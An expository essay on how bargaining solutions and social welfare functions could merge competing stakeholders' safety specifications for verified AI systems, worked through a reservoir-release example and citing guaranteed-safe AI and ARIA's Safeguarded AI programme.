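# Choosing a Bargaining Solution or Welfare Function to Merge AI Safety Specifications

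## What has to be merged, and what does a merging rule need to know?

A safety specification for an AI system is a formal statement of requirements for the system's behaviour, precise enough to check with a proof or a model checker (a program that searches a system's possible behaviours for violations). Several people, groups or institutions often have a stake in the same system, and each can have its own requirements. Someone then has to combine these into one specification, or at least use them to reach one decision about how the system will act.

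Economists have studied similar problems since the mid-twentieth century. Bargaining theorists study how parties who could all gain from an agreement should share the gain, and welfare economists study how to rank social outcomes by how well everyone fares in them. Four of their rules are the main candidates for merging safety specifications. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, the utilitarian rule maximises a sum of utilities, and the egalitarian rule maximises the smallest gain. All four need numbers as input, and much of the difficulty in applying them to AI is obtaining those numbers.

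### Guaranteed-safe AI

The problem is most acute when a specification has to support a proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the name guaranteed-safe AI to approaches that provide a quantitative guarantee about a system's behaviour. They argue that ordinary testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. The guarantee requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states in the model's terms which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a guarantee that outsiders can audit, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

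An appendix to the paper gives the formal version. A policy π is a complete rule for acting that takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, because modellers often cannot defend any single distribution. The specification ψ gives each policy, under each world model, a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range, for instance above 0.99. Dalrymple and colleagues capped the scale so that full satisfaction is possible and nothing pushes the system to keep optimising past it.

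The guarantee holds only relative to the world model and the specification. A verifier can correctly prove that a controller meets a specification that ignores half the people downstream. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation", but their definition includes no procedure for this. They also expect certificates to help parties who distrust one another, since each can check the certificate for itself, much as the signatories of nuclear treaties could check on one another's activities. To get that benefit, the parties must first agree on what to certify.

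David Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead authors, was also programme director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million effort by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check other AI systems in this way. In his thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), he warned that a recipe for making systems obey arbitrary specifications carries a substantial risk if the affected people had too little say in those specifications. To find people to work on this problem, ARIA issued a call for proposals on 15 October 2024, *Safeguarded AI* (ARIA, 2024), which offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences, for up to 18 months. Its list of open problems included "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases where stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences cannot be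 reconciled. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also suggests combining techniques for optimising several objectives with social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions.

### One dam, two parties

Suppose a water authority wants an AI controller to decide how much water to release from a reservoir each day. A fishery downstream needs a strong flow in spring, when the fish spawn. Farms around the reservoir need the same water in July. Each party can write its need as a specification. The fishery's specification holds if there is at least a 0.95 probability that the river's flow stays above 6 cubic metres per second every day from March to May. The farms' specification holds if there is at least a 0.9 probability that they receive at least 80 per cent of their summer allotment.

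One policy may satisfy both parties in a wet climate, but none does in a dry one. Giving each party its own controller does not solve this, because the dam has only one gate and water released in April is gone by July. The authority can merge what the parties want at three points: in the requirements, in the scores each party gives to possible courses of events, or in the choice among finished policies.

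Merging the requirements means writing one specification out of two. Joining them with "and" produces a specification that nothing can pass in the dry climate. Ranking them avoids this problem. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues mention a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority, so that a car may break a lower rule to keep a higher one. But someone must then decide whether the river outranks the fields, which is the original dispute.

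Voting on the clauses can produce a specification that contradicts itself. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* that naive aggregation of judgements can lead to logically inconsistent conclusions. Suppose one of three regulators wants to require both the spring flow and the summer allotment, another wants only the flow, and the third wants only the allotment. The last two also want a clause that forbids requiring both. Each regulator is consistent, but the flow, the allotment and the clause against requiring both all pass by two votes to one, so the merged specification requires both and forbids requiring both.

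Another option is to merge the parties' scores and keep their requirements separate. Each party scores every trajectory (one possible course of events, such as a single year of releases and water levels), and a formula combines the scores into one. In its call, ARIA suggests work of this kind, on methods that aggregate "reach-avoid" specifications (get to this state, stay out of that one) into an overall function for scoring trajectories. A combined score suits a training process, which needs a single target, but whoever writes the formula must decide how many points for the fishery make up for one point lost by the farms.

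Merging at the level of policies postpones the conflict further. Engineers train a range of policies, the verifier discards any that break a requirement nobody disputes (the dam must not overflow), and a rule picks one of the rest. ARIA's call also covers this approach, and suggests that researchers use machine learning to explore the efficient policies and find, in a reasonable number of iterations, the one that a bargaining solution selects. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) study people with different reward functions who must agree on one policy in a shared environment. They translate each person's preferences into volumes of the set of all patterns of behaviour that policies could produce. This allows voting methods such as approval voting to work even though there are infinitely many policies.

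### Utilities and the feasible set

A party's utility measures how good an outcome is for that party, on a scale where the party always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery is a random choice among policies with known probabilities. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a utility of 70 for the farms and 40 for the fishery does not mean that the farms are doing better. That would be an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one party's gain is larger or smaller than another's, and it needs grounds from outside the two scales.

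Say the water authority has three candidate policies, besides the fixed schedule that its human operators follow now, and that the parties value them like this:

| Policy | Fishery's utility | Farms' utility | Fishery's gain | Farms' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present schedule | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| River first | 50 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Shared water | 40 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Farms first | 10 | 120 | 0 | 100 |

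The authority could also toss a fair coin each January to choose between river first and farms first, which gives the fishery an expected utility of 30 and the farms 70. Such mixing is less unusual for AI systems than for dams. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, note that operators often route part of their traffic to one model and the rest to a fallback. In their example, three stakeholders each have a minimum acceptable utility, and each of the three options falls below at least one stakeholder's minimum. A mixture of 25, 60 and 15 per cent gives the stakeholders expected utilities of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, above their minimums of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3.

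On a graph with the fishery's utility on the horizontal axis and the farms' on the vertical axis, the four policies are the corners of a four-sided shape, and the lotteries between them fill it. This shape is the feasible set, which contains every combination of utilities that some available policy, or lottery over policies, can deliver. The present schedule is at the bottom left, with river first directly to its right, farms first directly above it, and shared water towards the upper right. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Here the efficient outcomes are the two edges that run from farms first, through shared water, to river first. The January coin toss is inside the shape and is not efficient, because shared water gives the farms the same 70 and the fishery 40 instead of 30.

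The present schedule also sets the disagreement point, which is the utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. A party's gain is its utility minus its utility at that point, so whoever chooses the point settles part of the bargain. If a court had already guaranteed the fishery a better flow, worth 30 to it rather than 10, shared water would bring it a gain of only 10, and farms first would leave it 20 worse off than no deal. The fallback is less obvious for AI systems than for a dam. Choo and colleagues mention the system now in production, an earlier approved policy, or a conservative baseline. Dalrymple and colleagues, in a sketch of how to define harm, measure harm against a "default utility" that depends on context.

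With the same numbers, the result can depend on whether a rule is applied to each year's outcome or to the expected utilities of the whole policy. The egalitarian rule scores an option by its smallest gain. If the table's figures are the result of one year, one party gains nothing under the coin toss in any given year, so the rule gives the toss zero every time. Applied to the expected utilities of the whole policy, the same rule gives the toss 20. A weighted sum gives the same answer both ways, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

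### Picking one outcome or ranking them all

A bargaining solution takes a feasible set S and a disagreement point d and returns one outcome, f(S, d), from the set. John Nash gave the problem this form in 1950. A social welfare function takes the utilities in an outcome and returns a number, W(u₁, …, uₙ), and so ranks all outcomes, feasible or not. The sum of utilities is a welfare function, so it can be calculated for one way of sharing water without knowing the alternatives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can't score an outcome this way, because it depends on the largest gain each party could get, which depends on the whole feasible set. Nash's product depends on the disagreement point but not on the feasible set. Once the parties have fixed that point, the product gives a number to every outcome that leaves nobody below it.

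A welfare function is easier for an engineer to use, because a training process compares candidate policies as it finds them and does not have the whole feasible set. A bargaining solution needs that set, or a good approximation of it, and may need recomputing each time the verifier clears a new policy. But it accounts for the fallback from the start, which a party that can walk away will want and a simple sum of utilities does not guarantee.

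Both kinds of rule also need a list of parties, which neither can supply. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone affected as a stakeholder, which will often mean the general public. They add that each group's weight should be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. In the reservoir example, the stakeholders would include the town that drinks the water, and perhaps people who have never heard of the dam.

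### What the funded team has produced

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists six funded teams. One, led by Markus Brill, is working on "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach" with Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg, Davide Grossi, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday. Boehmer also co-wrote the paper on stakeholders just mentioned. Two further papers from 2026, co-written by team members, come closer to the merging problem, but both deal with what is acceptable and neither covers bargaining.

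In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should consent to at all. Each voter reports a utility for every option and marks the options she finds acceptable. They exclude an option if too few voters accept it, if it harms some minority disproportionately, or if a decisively better option exists. To handle support and minorities together, they favour the approval-weighted veto core, which requires acceptance by at least half the voters. It also lets any group of s out of n voters, up to half of them, block a share s/(n − s) of the options, whatever everyone else reports. With 100 voters, a group of 20 can block the quarter of the options it likes least, and a group of 40 can block two-thirds.

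The protection for minorities changes some outcomes in practice. Dong and colleagues took 319 cases in which annotators had ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt. In 50 of them, a plain majority threshold let through a response that a minority with veto power in proportion to its size would have blocked. The same thing happened in 37 of 60 cases built from a survey on who should receive donated kidneys. The method assumes that voters report honestly, which the fishery and the farms might not do. It also produces a set of acceptable options, from which someone still has to make the final choice.

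The algorithm of Choo and colleagues needs much less information. It proposes lotteries, each stakeholder answers only yes or no, and it either finds a lottery that everyone accepts or establishes that none exists. Nobody has to compare one party's utility with another's. In the worst case, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, which is a modest requirement. But the algorithm may return any lottery that everyone accepts. If the minimums are the reservoir's disagreement point, the farms-first schedule is acceptable, since the fishery gets exactly its minimum of 10. Every other point in the feasible set is acceptable too, including the present schedule. To choose among them, the authority needs a bargaining solution or a welfare function, and for that it needs utilities. So far the parties have written down only a flow, an allotment and two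 probabilities.

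## How does a pass-or-fail requirement become a number?

The fishery's specification requires a strong spring flow with a probability of at least 0.95. A verifier can check this with a yes-or-no answer, but a bargaining rule needs utilities. Without the 0.95 threshold, the conversion is easy, because a party that cares only whether its requirement holds can use the probability that it holds as its utility.

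### Probability of satisfaction as a utility

Suppose the fishery puts the same value u₁ on every year in which the flow holds, and the same lower value u₀ on every year in which it fails. Under a policy that meets the requirement with probability p, its expected utility is

p·u₁ + (1 − p)·u₀ = u₀ + p·(u₁ − u₀).

The right-hand side is p multiplied by a positive constant and then shifted. Neither operation changes which lotteries a party prefers, so p itself can serve as the fishery's utility, with u₀ set to 0 and u₁ to 1. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003), in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*, call this "a canonical utility representation" for people who sort outcomes into good and bad. This representation assumes that the fishery ranks lotteries by expected utility and that one failed year is as bad as another.

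Any expected utility can be read as a probability. To measure how much a person values an outcome, an analyst asks for the probability p at which that person is indifferent between getting the outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) point out in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* that this probability is the utility. For a pass-or-fail party, the best outcome is a pass and the worst is a fail, so p is the probability of passing, which the analyst can take from the model of the river without interviewing anyone.

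The reservoir example can now use numbers that come from the requirements. In the dry climate, the water authority can choose from three policies. Release lets the water go in spring, Store holds it until July, and Split does some of each. If the parties don't agree, the authority keeps its present schedule, which meets neither requirement in this climate.

| Policy | Probability that the fishery's requirement holds | Probability that the farms' requirement holds |
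|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 0 |
| Split | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Store | 0 | 0.6 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Because the disagreement point is (0, 0), each party's gain equals its probability. Store gives the farms only 0.6 because in some years even a closed gate does not save enough water. A coin toss between Release and Store gives (0.5, 0.3), which is worse for the farms than Split and no better for the fishery, so the efficient outcomes run from Store through Split to Release. Both scales stop at 1 by convention, which does not establish that a secure spring matters as much to the fishery as a secure summer does to the farms. Stretching one of the scales has different effects under the four rules.

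The product of a policy's two numbers is the probability that both requirements hold only if the two events are independent. That can't be assumed here, because the same rain and the same gate decide both. For Split, the product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, but the actual probability is 0.4 if every good summer follows a good spring, and 0 if the water that saves the fish is always missing in July.

Such a product does have a meaning in the model of Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, where a mediator proposes an outcome without knowing how much each party will insist on. If the parties' minimum demands are independent, the product of the two acceptance probabilities is the chance that both accept. These probabilities are different from the numbers in the table. A party in that model is certain to accept the best outcome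 it could hope for, so the farms would accept Store with probability 1, although Store meets their requirement only 60 per cent of the time.

### Thresholds and multiple requirements

If a town below the dam demands that the yearly chance of an overflow be at most one in a million, we can score every policy within the limit 1 and all others 0, but this score is no longer an expected utility. For example, policy A might have no risk of overflow, policy B a risk of two in a million and policy C a risk of one in two. B and C both score 0, so the town should be indifferent between them. But a coin toss between A and B has a risk of one in a million and scores 1, while a coin toss between A and C has a risk of one in four and scores 0, so the town prefers the first toss. Someone who maximises expected utility and is indifferent between B and C would stay indifferent when each is mixed with A in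 the same proportion.

A threshold works better as a limit on what the parties may choose. The overflow risk of a lottery is the weighted average of the risks of its policies, so any lottery between two options that meet the limit also meets it, and the parties can bargain over the options that do. The authority must still decide whether the limit applies to the lottery or to each policy in it. If only the lottery has to comply, the coin toss between A and B is acceptable, even though it has a 50% chance of selecting a policy that breaks the limit.

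Thresholds also lose information. In the dry climate no policy reaches the farms' threshold of 0.9, so Release and Store both score 0 for them, although one never delivers their water and the other usually does. Risk curves, which are used in nuclear energy and aviation, are more fine-grained. They plot the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths they cause. ARIA asked applicants for ways to elicit such curves from society. A curve of acceptable risk sets a separate threshold for each level of harm, so it can allow accidents that kill one person far more often than accidents that kill a hundred.

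One party may also have several requirements. Say the fishery also wants a strong flow in October, when young fish move downstream. Let it value a good spring alone at a, a good October alone at b, and both together at a + b + c. Its expected utility is then

a·P(spring) + b·P(October) + c·P(both).

If a and b are 0, only the combination counts, so the fishery in effect has one requirement. If a and b are 1 and c is −1, one good season is enough. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares these conditions to failures in engineered systems, where components in series fail if any one fails and components in parallel fail only if all do. The verifier has to compute P(both) separately, because if each season is good with probability 0.5, the probability that both are good can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

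The fishery has to judge what the weights a, b and c should be, since its requirements do not contain them. An analyst cannot always replace the weights with targets. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that some utilities over several attributes cannot be expressed as the probability of meeting targets, though some well-known classes can be.

### Graded scores

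Engineers often measure by how much a system passes or fails. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, defines a score called robustness. For the requirement "the flow is above 6 today", the robustness is today's flow minus 6. For "every day in spring" it is the smallest of the daily scores, for "this and that" the smaller of the two scores, and for "this or that" the larger. If the lowest daily flow in spring is 7.5, the robustness for the season is 1.5, and if the lowest is 5.9, it is −0.1. The score helps in training because a policy that narrowly fails gets a better score than one that leaves the river dry.

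Average robustness is still the wrong utility for a party with a pass-or-fail requirement. Suppose one policy always has a margin of 0.5, while another has a margin of 3 in four years out of five and −1 in the other. The second has the higher average, 2.2, but it fails one year in five, while the first never fails.

Bordley and LiCalzi turn a graded score into a number between 0 and 1, without losing its meaning, by defining its utility as the probability that it meets an uncertain target. If biologists think the fish are equally likely to need 5, 6 or 7 cubic metres of water per second, a flow of 6.5 is enough with probability two-thirds, and a flow of 5.9 with probability one-third. Bordley and LiCalzi prove that anyone who satisfies the standard axioms for expected utility under uncertainty can be described in this way, so in principle the fishery can state any bounded preference for more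 water as a probability distribution over possible targets.

The simple version requires the target to be independent of the flow. But when spring is hot, the fish may need more water just when the river is low. Bordley and LiCalzi handle such cases by giving each state of the world its own target. The fishery would state its needs for hot and cool springs separately, and the model would weight the two results by how likely each kind of spring is.

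The Open Agency Architecture, a plan for safe AI that Dalrymple drafted before his ARIA thesis, called for features of trajectories that people can understand, each with a value between minus infinity and 0. The hope was that humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe if all the features stay near 0, and that an AI system can keep them there. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie (Davidad is Dalrymple's online name), illustrates how a crude measure can be enough. You don't need to understand music to know that your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. This feature could be 0 up to 80 decibels and, above that, minus the number of decibels over 80.

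Such a scale has no lowest value, so shifting and stretching can't fit it between 0 and 1. In an average, one extreme trajectory can outweigh everything else, and a one-in-a-million chance of −10,000,000 lowers the average as much as a certain −10. The parties can choose a tolerance and use the probability that every feature stays within it, which brings back pass or fail. They can also compress the scale with a curve such as the exponential function, which maps 0 to 1 and very negative values to nearly 0. But a curve changes which lotteries a party prefers, so whoever picks the curve is also making a claim about the party's attitude toward risk.

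### What a verifier can guarantee

The reservoir table assumes that everyone trusts one model of the climate. A verifier for guaranteed-safe AI works with a set of models, M, and reports a number that holds under all of them. For party i and policy π this is

Gᵢ(π) = the smallest value, over all models m in M, of the probability under m that π meets i's requirement.

Kolly and Segerie describe the same idea in the Open Agency Architecture, where the calculation uses the world model that gives the AI the lowest score. A "bargaining solver" then chooses among the candidate policies based on each stakeholder's expected utility under each one.

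Choosing between policies by lottery can give a higher worst-case number than any of the policies has alone, which cannot happen with ordinary probabilities of success. Suppose the snow above the reservoir melts in March according to one model and in May according to another, and nobody can say which model is more likely to be right. Opening the gate early is certain to meet the fishery's requirement under the first model and certain to fail under the second, and opening it late does the opposite, so each policy has a worst-case number of 0. Tossing a coin to choose between them succeeds half the time whichever model is right, so the coin toss has a worst-case number of 0.5.

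With expected utilities, a lottery between two options worth 0 is worth 0. A lottery's guarantee is at least the weighted average of its policies' guarantees, and it can be higher because the policies can have different worst cases. A party that goes by guarantees can therefore strictly prefer the coin toss to both policies, which no party with an expected utility would do. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it violates the assumptions of Nash's theory.

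The bargaining rules can still use guarantees as inputs. If the parties treat every pair of numbers below an achievable pair as achievable too, the feasible set is still convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. But it may extend well beyond the lines between individually verified policies, so the verifier has to check the lotteries as well. The coin toss also loses its guarantee once the coin lands. If the coin selects the early opening, the authority is running a policy that guarantees 0, and a regulator who certifies only the policy in force would reject it.

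An increase in a party's guarantee can overstate its gain under some models. Suppose the fishery's fallback met its requirement with probability 0.1 under a dry model and 0.8 under a wet one, and a new policy raised these to 0.6 and 0.9. The guarantee, which is the lower of the two probabilities, rises by 0.5, but the fishery gains only 0.1 under the wet model. The reservoir example avoids this problem because the present schedule gives both parties a probability of 0 under every model.

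Guarantees also depend on who supplies the models and how good the proofs are. Dalrymple, in an answer that Kolly and Segerie reproduce, envisaged collecting separate goals and "even differing world-models" from the stakeholders. The fishery could then lower its guarantees by bringing a more pessimistic model, without changing its requirement. If the proof technique is weak, a verifier may prove only 0.4 for the farms when the true worst case is 0.7. Kolly and Segerie reported that researchers could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but that model checking for trained agents still worked only in simple environments. A better verifier can therefore change the bargain over the dam even if the policies and the river stay the same.

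### Hard constraints and tradeable requirements

A score from 0 to 1 for how likely a requirement is to be met doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do. Suppose one policy's only flaw is a 2 per cent chance of disturbing a rowing club that requires quiet Sundays. Another policy never disturbs the club but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a flood that kills people in the town. The first policy scores 1 for the town and 0.98 for the club, and the second scores 0.99 for the town and 1 for the club. If the town and the club would each get 0 without an agreement, the second policy has both the larger sum and the larger product, so the utilitarian rule and the Nash solution both select the policy that risks a flood.

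One remedy is to let the verifier discard policies with too high a flood risk before the parties bargain. This fits the Open Agency Architecture, in which most requirements are negative, such as not raising anyone's probability of dying. But Kolly and Segerie expect even these requirements to conflict most of the time, so the stakeholders would still need to bargain.

It also matters how many requirements get this protection. If the farms' threshold of 0.9 became a hard constraint, no policy in the reservoir example would pass, since the farms can get at most 0.6. If only the fishery's threshold of 0.95 became one, the farms' best remaining option would be a lottery that picks Release 90 per cent of the time and Split 10 per cent, which meets the farms' requirement 4 per cent of the time. Every party therefore has a reason to call its own requirement hard. A hard constraint is easiest to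 defend when all the parties would accept it before knowing what they would lose by it, as with the flood.

### Building the requirements into one score

ARIA cited three works as examples of methods for combining several specifications into one trajectory score. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) comes closest to that description. It trains an agent on simple tasks and then combines them without further training. For each task, the agent learns to estimate the reward it can still expect for each place where it might finish. To do one task "and" another, it takes the smaller of the two estimates for each finishing place. To do one "or" the other, it takes the larger. In both cases, it then heads for the place with the highest combined estimate.

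Leahy and colleagues also address the problem of the flood and the rowing club. When every route to the goal crosses an unwanted region, a "minimum-violation" path enters as few of these regions as possible and treats them all alike. A "prioritised safety" path avoids certain regions entirely, even if it has to take a long detour. To train an agent to take the second kind of path, they multiply the penalty at each level of badness by a large factor. If each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the factor is 100, the penalty is 10 for passing through an unwanted region and 1,000 for passing through a forbidden one. In an environment without chance, the factor is the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid an unwanted region. The order of priorities is therefore not strict, because a long enough detour outweighs the penalty.

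The method works in grid worlds and a physics simulator, but the proofs assume an environment without chance, and a river involves chance. The method also handles only one user's tasks. If the authority took the smaller of the fishery's score and the farms' score, it would be comparing the two parties' scales directly, which the method does not justify.

*Pareto Fronts for Compositionally Solving String Diagrams of Parity Games* (Watanabe, 2024) addresses systems that are too large to check in one piece. Many verification problems, including checking requirements about time, reduce to solving a parity game, which two players play on a graph. Watanabe cuts a game into pieces with entrances and exits and solves each piece separately. Even if the whole game has a single objective, a piece has several, because the best way to leave it depends on what lies beyond each exit. The algorithm therefore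 keeps a Pareto front for each piece, the set of results that no other result beats, and joins the fronts together. The time to compute a piece's front grows exponentially only with the number of its exits.

The dam problem can be divided in this way. Spring is one piece, and its exits are a full or a low reservoir on the first of June. The authority cannot pick the best spring policy without knowing what stored water will be worth in July, so it should keep every efficient combination of spring flow and stored water until it has analysed the summer. Parity games end in a win or a loss, but Watanabe had already used the same idea for Markov decision processes, where chance affects what happens next. This kind of method could compute the efficient outcomes for a large system, but the parties would still have to choose among them.

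The remaining work on ARIA's list, Wolpert and Bono (2010), *A theory of unstructured bargaining using distribution-valued solution concepts*, starts from utilities and does not show how to get them from a specification. In experiments, people who bargain freely reach many different outcomes in the same situation, so Wolpert and Bono predict a probability for each outcome. From modified versions of Nash's axioms they derive a power law, in which an outcome's probability depends on the product of the parties' gains, each raised to a power that reflects the party's bargaining strength. The journal version, Wolpert and Bono (2013), *Predicting Behavior in Unstructured Bargaining with a Probability Distribution*, applies the model to simulated negotiations over rerouting aircraft and shows how a regulator could use it to choose which options to allow.

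The water authority could use the model in the same way, to forecast what the fishery and the farms would agree to on their own. The model also applies when parties choose from a short list of options without lotteries, as people usually do when they bargain. If the parties considered only the three policies in the table, and each had some bargaining strength, the model would predict Split with probability 1, because Release and Store each leave one party with no gain.

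## What do the four rules choose when given the same options?

In the dry climate, the water authority can choose Release, Split or Store, and both parties get 0 without an agreement. On a graph with the fishery's probability on the horizontal axis and the farms' on the vertical, the efficient outcomes form a bent line from Store, (0, 0.6), through Split, (0.5, 0.4), to Release, (1, 0). For each point the fishery gains, the farms lose 0.4 of a point between Store and Split and 0.8 between Split and Release. The four rules choose four different outcomes on this line.

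### Adding the utilities

The utilitarian rule picks the feasible outcome with the largest total,

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

On the graph, outcomes with the same total lie on a line that slopes down at 45 degrees, and the rule picks the outcome on the outermost such line that touches the feasible set. Release has a total of 1, Split 0.9 and Store 0.6, so the rule picks Release. Each point the fishery gains takes less than a point from the farms, so the total keeps growing until the farms have nothing left. The rule ignores the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008) notes in his survey of bargaining rules, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, that the rule can therefore leave a party worse off than no deal, and that allowing only outcomes at least as good as disagreement for everyone solves this. That restriction would not help the farms, because their fallback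 is 0, the same as they get under Release.

Adding up welfare is an old idea that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all took for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The economist John Harsanyi argued for it in the 1950s, when it was out of favour. He opens *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* by conceding that the naive version, a sum of utilities measured and compared by intuition, had not survived economists' criticism.

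Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group ranks lotteries by expected utility, as a rational individual would, and that whenever every member finds x at least as good as y, so does the group. The group's utility must then be a constant plus a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights. Someone can reject the assumption about lotteries, which the other three rules all violate, so Diffractor's conclusion in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that a weighted sum is "the only sane way" to combine utilities is too strong. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The plain sum sets them all to 1, so in the reservoir example a point of probability counts the same for the fishery as for the farms.

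### Multiplying the gains

The solution that Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed for two parties uses gains instead of utilities and multiplies them. With n parties, it is the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

among the outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point d. For two parties, the product is the area of a rectangle with one corner at the disagreement point and the opposite corner at the outcome, so the Nash solution is the outcome with the largest rectangle. Release and Store have flat rectangles with no area, and Split has an area of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

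Lotteries don't improve on this. A lottery that picks Release 10 per cent of the time and Split otherwise gives the fishery 0.55 and the farms 0.36, with a product of 0.198. Replacing Release with Store gives them 0.45 and 0.42, with a product of 0.189. The move towards Release raises the fishery's gain by 10 per cent and cuts the farms' by 10 per cent, while the move towards Store cuts the fishery's by 10 per cent and raises the farms' by only 5 per cent. The Nash solution is the point from which no small move raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

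Maximizing the product of gains can lower the total gain in return for a more equal split, as Nash's own example shows. Bill and Jack barter some belongings, and each item has a point value for each of them. The product is largest when Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 points better off and Jack 5. The ball is worth 2 points to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18. But the gains would then be 14 and 4, and the product would fall from 60 to 56.

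### Equal fractions and equal gains

Split gives the fishery half of the most it could get and the farms two-thirds of the most they could get. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a solution for two parties that makes these fractions equal. If aᵢ is party i's ideal utility, the highest it can reach while nobody else falls below the disagreement point, the rule maximises the smallest of the fractions

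(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (aᵢ − dᵢ).

On the graph, this means drawing a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and stopping where the line leaves the feasible set.

The ideal point in the reservoir example is (1, 0.6), which no policy delivers. If both parties get the same fraction k of their best, the outcome is (k, 0.6k). On the steep stretch between Split and Release, the farms' number is 0.8 minus 0.8 times the fishery's, so 0.6k = 0.8 − 0.8k and k = 4/7. The authority can reach this point with a lottery that picks Split with probability 6/7 and Release with probability 1/7, which gives the fishery about 0.571 and the farms about 0.343.

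The definition of the ideal point can change the result. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) describes a variant by Kalai and Rosenthal in which a party's ideal is the most it could get from any feasible outcome, including ones that leave others below their fallback. Suppose the present schedule met the fishery's requirement one year in four. Store would then be worse for the fishery than no deal, so the farms' ideal would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 under the standard rule but stay at 0.6 under the variant. The standard rule would give the fishery 0.659 and the farms 0.273, while the variant would give the fishery 0.625 and the farms 0.3.

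The egalitarian rule maximises the smallest gain, uᵢ − dᵢ. On the graph, the 45-degree line rising from the disagreement point leaves the feasible set between Store and Split, where the farms' utility is 0.6 minus 0.4 times the fishery's. Setting both utilities equal to k gives k = 0.6 − 0.4k, so each party gets 3/7, or about 0.429, from a lottery that picks Split with probability 6/7 and Store with probability 1/7.

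The egalitarian rule belongs to a family that Kalai (1977) introduced in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. Every rule in the family keeps the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, which the egalitarian rule sets at one to one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also divides gains in a ratio, five to three in favour of the fishery here, but that ratio depends on the most each party could gain, so adding a policy to the options can change it.

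| Rule | Choice with lotteries | Fishery | Farms | Choice without lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Release | 1 | 0 | Release |
| Nash | Split | 0.5 | 0.4 | Split |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6/7 Split, 1/7 Release | 0.571 | 0.343 | Split |
| Egalitarian | 6/7 Split, 1/7 Store | 0.429 | 0.429 | Split |

With two parties, the Nash outcome always lies between the egalitarian and utilitarian outcomes or coincides with one of them. How close it is to each depends on the options. *The Nash bargaining solution* proposes a measure of this closeness based on the ratio of the two parties' utilities at the Nash outcome.

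The rules differ less when the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line. If the engineers had found only Release and Store, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would both choose a fair coin toss between them, which gives the fishery 0.5 and the farms 0.3. Money can also make the line straight. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* observes that when the parties can pay each other enough for any change of policy, both rules maximize the total surplus and split it equally. If Bill and Jack had money and valued it equally, Bill would keep his ball and pay Jack until each was 9 points better off.

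### When the smallest gain cannot grow

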